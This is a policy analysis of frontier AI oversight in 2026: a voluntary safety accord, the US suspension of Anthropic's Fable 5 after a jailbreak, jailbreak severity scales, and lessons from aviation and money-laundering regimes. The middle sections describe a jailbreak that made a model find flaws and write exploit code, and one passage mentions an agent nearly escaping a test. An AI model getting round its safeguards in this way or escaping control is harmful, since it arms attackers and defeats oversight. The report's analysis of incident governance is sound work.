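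The Accord asks for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It originally had no dates. The companies and the administration's task force set some at a meeting on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended; prevent unintended hacking | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
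| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first two layers depend on managers who may be under pressure to release a model. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). An auditor with enough access might have taken those concerns to the board.

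But the Accord gives the companies a lot of discretion. Each chooses its own auditor, and Stan points out that the auditor's work has no deadline. B could hire a respected firm on 30 December and show it very little until the summer. The wording for the board committee is weaker still, since the companies only "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

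The auditor reports to B's board. A can find out whether B has hired an auditor, but the Accord gives A no way to see what the auditor found. Each company also adopts its own minimum standards, so all six could differ. The signatories agreed to use regular meetings to develop common standards and best practices, which may reduce these differences.

The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, treats this as the essence of the deal. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk.

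Breaking a public promise has consequences, especially if customers or the government are watching. The promise could also gain a little legal force in California. If B copied the Accord's commitments into its published safety framework and then ignored them, the attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53. B can avoid this by leaving the commitments out of the framework.

### The bill that failed on the same day

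While the executives were at the White House, a Republican objection in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. Its sponsor, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

A single senator's objection can stop a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it without the usual vote, so the episode doesn't show how a majority would have voted. The House seemed no more eager to legislate. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Duball adds that Johnson considered an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete, and that Trump still opposed a federal law.

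The difference between the bill and the Accord is large for a developer deciding whether to comply. Under the bill's mandatory review, the developer would know that the law also required other developers to submit their models. Under the Accord and the June order, it has to rely on them to do so voluntarily.

### Does a test count on the other side of the Atlantic?

Neither the June order nor the AI Act provides for accepting the other side's tests of frontier models. The American procedure also produces no result that could count as a pass, because the classified benchmark only determines whether a model's hacking ability is high enough for the procedure to apply. A model may fall below that threshold and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the benchmark doesn't measure how good a model's safeguards are. The European Code asks developers to consider both biological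 weapons and safeguards, as well as loss of control and large-scale manipulation of people.

The American and European arrangements could be interoperable without mutual recognition, because B could still use some American results in Europe. If CAISI tested the model on unclassified tasks and gave B a full report, B could include the report in the documentation it sends to the AI Office. The AI Office might then decide that it needn't repeat the test.

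The classified results are much harder to reuse. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't mention European officials. Even if B could tell the AI Office that its model was below the threshold, the Office wouldn't know what the threshold was, what tasks the NSA had used or how many attempts it had allowed. The Office could accept the NSA's finding without checking it or test the model again.

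European findings also don't carry over easily to the United States. The AI Office must protect the trade secrets it obtains, and even if a confidentiality arrangement allowed it to share its findings, an American agency would have no duty to act on them.

If a developer doesn't have time for duplicate American and European tests, it will drop the American one, which is voluntary, and keep the European one, which it can be fined for refusing. But the American test is the one designed to happen before release. If American and European authorities accepted each other's unclassified results, the developer would save money and have less reason to skip the pre-release test.

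### Can a secret threshold reassure a rival?

Suppose A and B have each promised to let the government examine every covered model before partners receive it, and another rule penalizes breaking that promise. As in the earlier game with pL at 1.5, A complies if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to comply. A puts the chance at 60%.

B then releases a strong model without any visible delay. If B keeps its promise, it can do this only when its model falls below the secret threshold, which A expects half the time. If B breaks its promise, it always releases at once. In 100 such situations, A would expect 30 immediate releases from an honest B (half of 60) and 40 from a dishonest one. The chance that B has kept its promise is now 30 out of 70, or about 43%. A does better by deviating, although B may have done nothing wrong.

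With a published threshold, A could estimate whether B's model was covered and check that the government hadn't quietly raised the threshold for a favoured company.

There are still good reasons for secrecy. A realistic hacking test may use unpatched vulnerabilities, and publishing it would reveal them to criminals. Publication could also reveal what the NSA knows about foreign hackers' methods. Developers could train their models on published tasks, or adjust the models to score just below a published threshold. A secret threshold is harder to evade, although a developer allowed to ask about one model after another could gradually work out what it is.

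Secrecy may also slow a race like the one that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. If the government announced that B's new model was covered, A would learn that B had made a breakthrough in hacking and might hurry to catch up.

These arguments apply mainly to the tasks, the scores and perhaps the threshold. They are much weaker for the framework's procedures, and the 28 organisations asked for little more than those procedures. The government could publish the rules and the names of participating developers. It could then confirm that it had examined a particular model, without revealing the score or whether the model was covered. If it did this for every frontier model, A would know that B had kept its promise without learning anything about B's hacking ability.

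Such an announcement would be less convincing to a rival abroad. A Chinese developer has little reason to believe the NSA about an American model and cannot check a classified benchmark. Independent experts from a country both sides trusted might be more convincing, but they would need the kind of access to the tests and the model that the security argument is meant to prevent.

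## Who may use the strongest models: vetted access and the June 2026 suspension

A model that can break into computer networks is useful to the people who protect hospitals and banks, but dangerous if criminals can use it. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their models' strongest hacking abilities only to users they have vetted. In June 2026 the US government imposed a different test, based on nationality, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all customers.

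### Two versions of the same model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

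Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests; finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block |
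| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws; installing updates; studying logs | Allow |

Vetting matters most for high-risk dual use. A bank may hire a security firm to break into the bank's network, and the firm's requests to the model could look the same as a thief's. A classifier can't tell from the request who is asking or whether the bank has agreed. Anthropic therefore expects Fable 5 to refuse such work until the company has better ways to limit it to people it knows to be honest.

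This caution also hinders honest users. When Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes this happening during a search for published research on jailbreaks.

Glasswing's partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and organisations outside the United States. They use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. OpenAI has its own access tiers for security researchers and companies, including Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Some researchers complain that they don't understand what access they have or how much testing it allows. RUSI also asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do.

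RUSI calls the companies' access standards fragmented and ad hoc. A firm that Anthropic has approved therefore probably has to go through separate checks to use OpenAI's model. Expulsions may not carry over either. If Anthropic expels a security firm for using Mythos 5 to rob a client, and OpenAI never hears about it, the firm can continue with OpenAI's model and has lost little. A shared register of approvals and expulsions would give firms more to lose by abusing their access, but if each company had to accept the other's approvals, a dishonest firm would apply to whichever checked less carefully.

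### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department restricted both versions of the model.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order on voluntary testing before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
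| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask the department to explain its decision |
| 23 June | An American legal technology company sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to partners the government has approved |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans'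 access to both models too. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick didn't explain what the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic later confirmed that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

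A nationality restriction is hard to enforce on an online service. An exporter of machinery can track serial numbers and visit the buyer's warehouse, but R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that an AI company usually has only an email address, an internet address and a registration form. Users can disguise their location, and nothing in the directive stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers to a foreigner. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* also advised business customers to look for internal software that might call the models automatically on behalf of foreign staff.

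### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and described the export control as a last resort. The legal reasoning for such a step, which Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that if foreigners may be about to obtain a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical argument later.

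Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only routine defensive work. It repeated the exercise with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it listed, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but most of the models it tested were publicly available, so anyone with the Amazon report could have checked its claim. The government published no comparable evidence. Anthropic also reports that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That assessment doesn't settle how dangerous the jailbreak was, because strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

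The company warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all releases if the same standard applied to everyone. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* offers some support for this, describing research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. Anthropic said testers had found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5.

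The timing and the choice of company also raised suspicions. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restriction. An essay on the security website War on the Rocks argues that officials needed a structured process even if the technical case was sound, because without one they had taken one technology company's word over another's.

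### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. The department can send one privately and make it effective immediately. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on new technology essential to national security. The ban covered every foreign national, so a Norwegian hospital lost access on the same terms as a Chinese intelligence agency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that a regulation about a few countries should support such a broad ban.

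The main legal dispute is about what counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. A foreign Anthropic engineer who works with the model's weights probably receives the technology. An ordinary user receives only answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers or those of its cloud providers.

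The Commerce Department's past decisions favour Anthropic here. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law doesn't cover it.

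The government could respond that foreign developers can train their own models on Fable 5's answers and gain much of its ability. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. Since the possibility of difficult reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

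The government may have a better argument, which is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, gives the example of a foreign user who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. That user has obtained restricted information without seeing the weights. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

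Two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to regain access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, asked a federal court to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether using a model is an export. The government could try the same approach again.

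### What Anthropic agreed to

The department relaxed the ban in two stages. On 26 June it removed the licence requirement only for Mythos 5, and only for organisations named in an annex to a new letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed the risk of diversion, that is, of the model reaching people outside the approved group. The more restricted model came back first because its few users were easier to check.

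Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

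Anthropic said that, under the arrangement, it will give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its engineers available to help. It will also quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and supply computing power for government research. Anthropic has trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

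These terms connect evaluations, incident reports and access for Anthropic, but not for its competitors. If Anthropic stops reporting, it could lose its customers again. The phrase "address security risks" is also vague enough for the government to find a breach whenever it wants to.

The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to vetted partners. OpenAI complied and delayed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes a short, government-approved list of partners. This was a request rather than an order, but OpenAI had good reason to agree after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

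Trump's June order created no mandatory licence, but by the end of the month Lutnick had said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Developers could reasonably conclude that they now needed permission, but they did not know how to get it.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

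The trouble in June arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic then published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

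An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures.

| Measure | Scores low if... | Scores high if... |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | It greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works on only one flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many attempts | The model does most of the work |
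| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use. Assessors may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another one.

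Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the level is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and attackers gain nothing from the model's help.

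Applying the scale to the June dispute would have directed attention to capability gain. Amazon's finding would have scored at or near zero on this measure if Anthropic's tests were right, and high if Sacks was right. Officials could have investigated by giving the same task to other public models.

The drawback of measuring against existing tools is that one careless release makes other developers' weak safeguards look less serious. Suppose Developer A's safeguards keep its model from finding a certain kind of flaw, and Developer B releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards. A jailbreak of A's model now gives attackers little that they can't get from B, so the jailbreak's level falls. The lower level accurately reflects the added danger, but if penalties depended on it, B's release would also reduce A's penalty. An authority could avoid this by judging B's release separately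 instead of treating it as one of the existing tools.

Under the discoverability measure, a jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence scores lower than the same one posted online, which gives the developer a reason to welcome private reports. The lower score may also tempt the developer to keep the researcher quiet for longer than the repair requires.

### Who uses the scale, and who should own it

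Anthropic proposed using the scale to decide how quickly to respond to jailbreaks. For the most severe, it would start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also opened a channel for security researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Wider adoption of CJS is less certain. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. The system closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but proposing it does not amount to adopting CJS. The safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 could also adopt such a scale. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to launch the body without government oversight.

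The newsletter Resilient Cyber doubts that companies should own a scale that grades their own products. It would prefer an independent organisation such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the conflict of interest he describes is real, because a low score in June would have been worth a lot of money to Anthropic.

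He also draws a warning from the scores that security teams have long given to ordinary software flaws. Organisations used these scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer matters. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CJS measures the technique and lets the assessor decide how to account for this difference.

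### The CNAS proposal

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that the government assess jailbreaks itself. CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling new jailbreaks. After receiving a report, they would reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and assess its severity, then inform the rest of the government and decide how much to make public.

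CNAS has four measures. Universality and diffusion correspond roughly to breadth and discoverability in Anthropic's scale, and "unlocks", the danger of what the model reveals, is close to capability gain. But CNAS also measures how deep a jailbreak goes, meaning whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Its measures also cover dangers other than hacking, so a jailbreak that revealed how to make a biological weapon could score high, while CJS would not cover it.

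The response would depend on the assessment. For a mild jailbreak, the developer might only need to repair the safeguard. For a more serious one, it might have to limit access to users with verified identities, and in the worst cases close public access. The government could also strengthen the systems attackers were likely to target. In June, the Commerce Department chose its response without publishing an assessment of the danger.

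Testing every reported jailbreak on several models, as in CNAS's process, would also make it harder for a company to damage a competitor by reporting a flaw that its own model shares, because the tests would reveal the flaw in both. An honest company might also be more willing to report if it knew that one disputed finding wouldn't take its supplier's model offline. Amazon, which reportedly supplied the June finding, is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

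### Penalties that also hit the compliant

A severe penalty deters companies from breaking rules only if they can avoid it by complying. Anthropic had worked with the US and British governments on testing Fable 5 before its release, and had broken no published rule about jailbreaks. The government says Anthropic refused a request, but the company had no published standard for judging whether the request was reasonable.

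In the two-developer game, suppose an authority also mistakenly cuts off a complying developer with probability r. If B complies, A now gets 3 − rL by complying and 4 − pL by deviating, so A does better by complying only when (p − r)L is above 1. When p is 0.5, L is 3 and the authority makes no mistakes, (p − r)L is 1.5, and A complies if it trusts B enough. If r rises to 0.2, (p − r)L falls to 0.9, and A does better by deviating even if it is certain that B will comply.

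A common scale could reduce r, because a developer would know which findings were likely to lead to a suspension and could test for them beforehand. But it would help only if officials had to use it and published the consequences of each level. A developer told only that a jailbreak of its model is rated CJS-3 doesn't know whether it has a week to fix the problem or must shut down the service that evening.

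### What the suspension taught other countries

The suspension interrupted defensive work in allied countries and weakened their cyber capabilities, according to Axios. An article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the suspension was meant to stop attackers but hurt defenders. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

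European governments and companies were already working to develop their own AI. RUSI cites a European Commission package to develop European AI tools and infrastructure, and a plan by British companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Projects of this size take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the suspension probably didn't cause them, but it gave their supporters a much better argument. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit that month, but they didn't discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusions.

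Competitors responded faster. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model the next day and advertised its borderless access. Sakana, a Japanese company, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". These companies can't have built their models in response to the directive, but they quickly used it in their marketing.

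Such alternatives make access conditions less effective at enforcing safety rules. Suppose an allied country values access to American models at 3 and puts the burden of following the attached safety rules at 1. It could instead ignore the rules and use a domestic or open model worth 1.5. If access is certain, following the rules is worth 2, so the country accepts them. If there is a 30% chance that the United States will cut off access even if the country complies, the expected value of following the rules falls to 1.1, because the country bears their burden either way. It then chooses the alternative.

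If a published process reduced the chance of an arbitrary cut-off to 10%, keeping the rules would be worth 1.7 and the country would accept them again. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why allies, as well as developers, need assurances. A Glasswing partner abroad could do little to earn such assurances in June. Anthropic had already vetted its international partners, but when it announced the end of the export controls, it was still coordinating with the US government over when they could return to Mythos 5.

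## Two older regimes that tie access to audits: aviation and money laundering

When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, there was no published standard for jailbreaks or published procedure for restoring access. Civil aviation and anti-money-laundering regulation have had published standards and procedures for restoring access for decades. In each, outside experts assess how well a government supervises its companies, and a bad result makes it harder for those companies to do business abroad.

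### Common standards for flying

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, grew out of a convention that countries signed in Chicago in 1944. The convention's 19 annexes cover subjects such as pilots' licences, aircraft operation and airworthiness. A country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, so other countries can find out where its rules differ.

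Countries don't always keep up with ICAO's standards. *Desempeño de la Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil*, a report by Mexico's federal audit office (Auditoría Superior de la Federación), lists five amendments that ICAO issued between 2018 and 2021. By 2021 Mexico had written 77% to 90% of each of four amendments into its own rules, and none of the fifth.

ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*, its auditors check whether a country has implemented eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. These include aviation laws, trained inspectors, licensing, surveillance and the ability to get safety problems fixed. Each country receives a percentage score. South Africa's rose from 91.23% in 2023 to a preliminary 95.12% in April 2026, according to the law firm Deneys.

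If ICAO finds a serious gap, it can publish a "significant safety concern", but it can't close any country's market. The United States uses ICAO's standards to decide when to close its own market.

### The American ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign safety authorities in 1992. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* rates countries on ICAO's eight elements of safety oversight. Airlines from a Category 1 country may apply to start flights to the United States, while airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights but can't add any. US airlines also can't sell seats on Category 2 airlines' planes under their own flight codes (code-sharing). The rating doesn't restrict flights between other countries, such as a Mexican airline's flights to Madrid.

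The early assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities examined. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, which a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) presents as broad evidence that the programme works. The comparison probably overstates the programme's success, because the FAA removes a country from the list when its airlines have no flights or code-shares with the United States and the two authorities have little contact. A country that stops trying to reach Category 1 can therefore drop out of the figures.

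The same statement made the programme tougher by having the FAA act before a reassessment ends. Once the FAA notifies a country of a reassessment, it freezes that country's flights and code-shares at current levels and stops accepting the country's approvals under existing mutual recognition agreements.

### Mexico loses its rating

Mexico had already spent four months in Category 2 in 2010, which its government blamed on a shortage of inspectors, according to Mexico News Daily. The FAA suggested then that Mexico create a more independent regulator, and nine years later Mexico created the AFAC. The FAA assessed the new agency remotely in October 2020 and February 2021.

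| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 – February 2021 | The FAA makes 28 findings, four of which Mexico resolves before the final result |
| 25 May 2021 | The FAA moves Mexico to Category 2 |
| August 2021 – April 2022 | FAA specialists make six visits, and the two agencies close the other 24 findings |
| June 2022 | A practice audit finds 39 more shortcomings |
| Late 2022 | Mexico's transport minister says nearly 80% of the 39 are dealt with |
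| June 2023 | The FAA finishes a new audit |
| 14 September 2023 | Mexico returns to Category 1 |

The 28 findings covered all eight elements. The AFAC paid its technical staff too little to keep enough of them, and it lacked an adequate system for checking pilots' and controllers' language skills. The FAA also found no evidence that the AFAC took proper action when it discovered a deficiency.

The FAA set out the ban on new routes and offered expert help in *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexican airlines also couldn't add aircraft to their US services, and Mexican workshops couldn't maintain US airlines' planes. The AFAC counted 13 airlines and 222 routes affected.

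Mexico's deputy transport minister hoped the country would recover its air safety rating in under three months, as Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance* reported, but the recovery took almost 28 months. The two governments agreed on up to ten five-day visits by American specialists, who worked through a plan with 97 tasks. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) credits this work for the recovery.

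### What the downgrade cost

Cranky Flier's *The Handcuffs Are Off, Mexican Airlines Can Grow Again* shows that Mexican airlines' schedules to the United States froze in May 2021, while the low-cost airlines kept growing elsewhere. Volaris used bigger planes to get around the limit on flights.

The head of Mexico's air transport chamber put the airlines' losses at more than $1 billion, according to Skift (2023). She represented those airlines, so the figure may be too high. Averaged over the 25 months before she gave it, the loss was about $40 million a month. Unlike a single fine, a loss that grows every month gives a government a reason to act quickly.

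Foreign competitors could still expand. American Airlines' share of traffic between the two countries rose from 12% in 2019 to 21% in the first half of 2022, according to Airgways' *EEUU domina mercado de México* (2022), although the pandemic had also disrupted the market. A downgrade does little harm to the country imposing it, which makes the threat more credible but also raises suspicion of protectionism. The FAA's best answer is that it judges other countries by ICAO's standards, which they have accepted, not by American regulations.

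A low country rating hurts careful airlines as much as careless ones. Aeromexico couldn't raise inspectors' pay, however well it maintained its planes, but it could press its government to do so. Country ratings rely on airlines applying that pressure.

### Closing findings without fixing the regulator

The practice audit produced 39 new findings only ten weeks after all 28 earlier ones had been closed. The Auditoría Superior de la Federación concluded that the AFAC needed to work out why the original problems had arisen. The AFAC replied with a programme for answering ICAO's audit questions, but the Auditoría rejected this as a substitute for identifying the causes.

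Mexico changed its rules on accident investigation, but that did not fix the system. The FAA had warned of a conflict of interest because Mexico's civil aviation agency, the AFAC, both investigated accidents and punished those responsible. Mexico moved investigations to its transport ministry in August 2021, but the AFAC still funded the investigators, who said they were 41 people short. They had established the probable cause of only five of the 348 accidents and incidents recorded in 2021. Investigations can take two to five years, but they had finished only four of the 179 from 2019.

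The improvement also didn't last. ICAO made 142 observations about Mexico in February 2024, and Mexico Business News reported in May that unresolved concerns about navigation services could lead to another downgrade. Aviacionline's *Auditoría de OACI revela falencias en supervisión de servicios de navegación aérea* reported that ICAO was worried about the AFAC's inspections of radio navigation aids. Mexico kept its American rating, which follows a separate process.

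By October 2026 a new FAA audit had found 21 problems in Mexico's air safety. Mexico has until December to fix them or its airlines could again lose the right to add flights to the United States, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). A final decision is expected in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026). Unnamed sources in El Financiero's *EU detecta fallas clave en la AFAC y enciende alertas* (2026) blamed the problems on poor English, too few staff and too little money.

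Governments evidently still respond to the threat of losing access, but someone has to keep auditing them. Na’a (2026) reports in *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* that Mexico plans to raise the AFAC's budget and hire 100 people. The Dominican Republic changed its aviation law during an American audit to keep its Category 1 rating, according to ensegundos.do (2024).

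### Confidential reports from pilots

Audits of regulators reveal little about what happens in a cockpit. The United States uses the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, to learn about that. It followed a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident and told their own company, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

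The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over. NASA has no power over pilots and no reason to protect airlines. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others send reports to NASA, where analysts remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to a public database or warn anyone about a hazard.

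Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high, then reports the error to NASA within ten days and keeps the receipt. If the FAA discovers the error from radar records, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. FAA rules also forbid the agency from using her report against her.

The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct showing that someone isn't competent to hold a licence. It also excludes any pilot whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names.

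Singapore's prime minister had aviation's study of near misses in mind when he proposed his pilot scheme for AI. A similar system could let an engineer report that an agent had almost escaped from a test, without needing her managers' permission or giving evidence to a prosecutor. A government testing institute that cannot issue fines could collect the reports, as NASA does for aviation.

But the system alone would do little about companies that deviate from what they agreed to. A company that secretly skips an agreed test does so on purpose, and aviation's reporting rules don't protect deliberate violations. Anonymity would also be harder to preserve, because perhaps half a dozen companies train the most capable models, while thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft. A report about an agent with an unusual design could identify the company, and perhaps the engineer, even without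 a name.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its 40 Recommendations say, for example, that banks should check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, and that governments should be able to find out who really owns a company. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the Recommendations, most through regional bodies, although they are not a treaty.

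Experts from other member countries review each country's laws and visit it. They rate it on each of the FATF's 40 Recommendations and on 11 measures of effectiveness, such as whether the authorities prosecute money launderers. A country with poor results normally has a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with an agreed plan to fix the problems.

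South Africa joined the grey list in February 2023 with 22 items to complete. The FATF removed it in October 2025, after inspectors visited to confirm the changes. South Africa spent 32 months on the list, a little longer than Mexico spent in Category 2.

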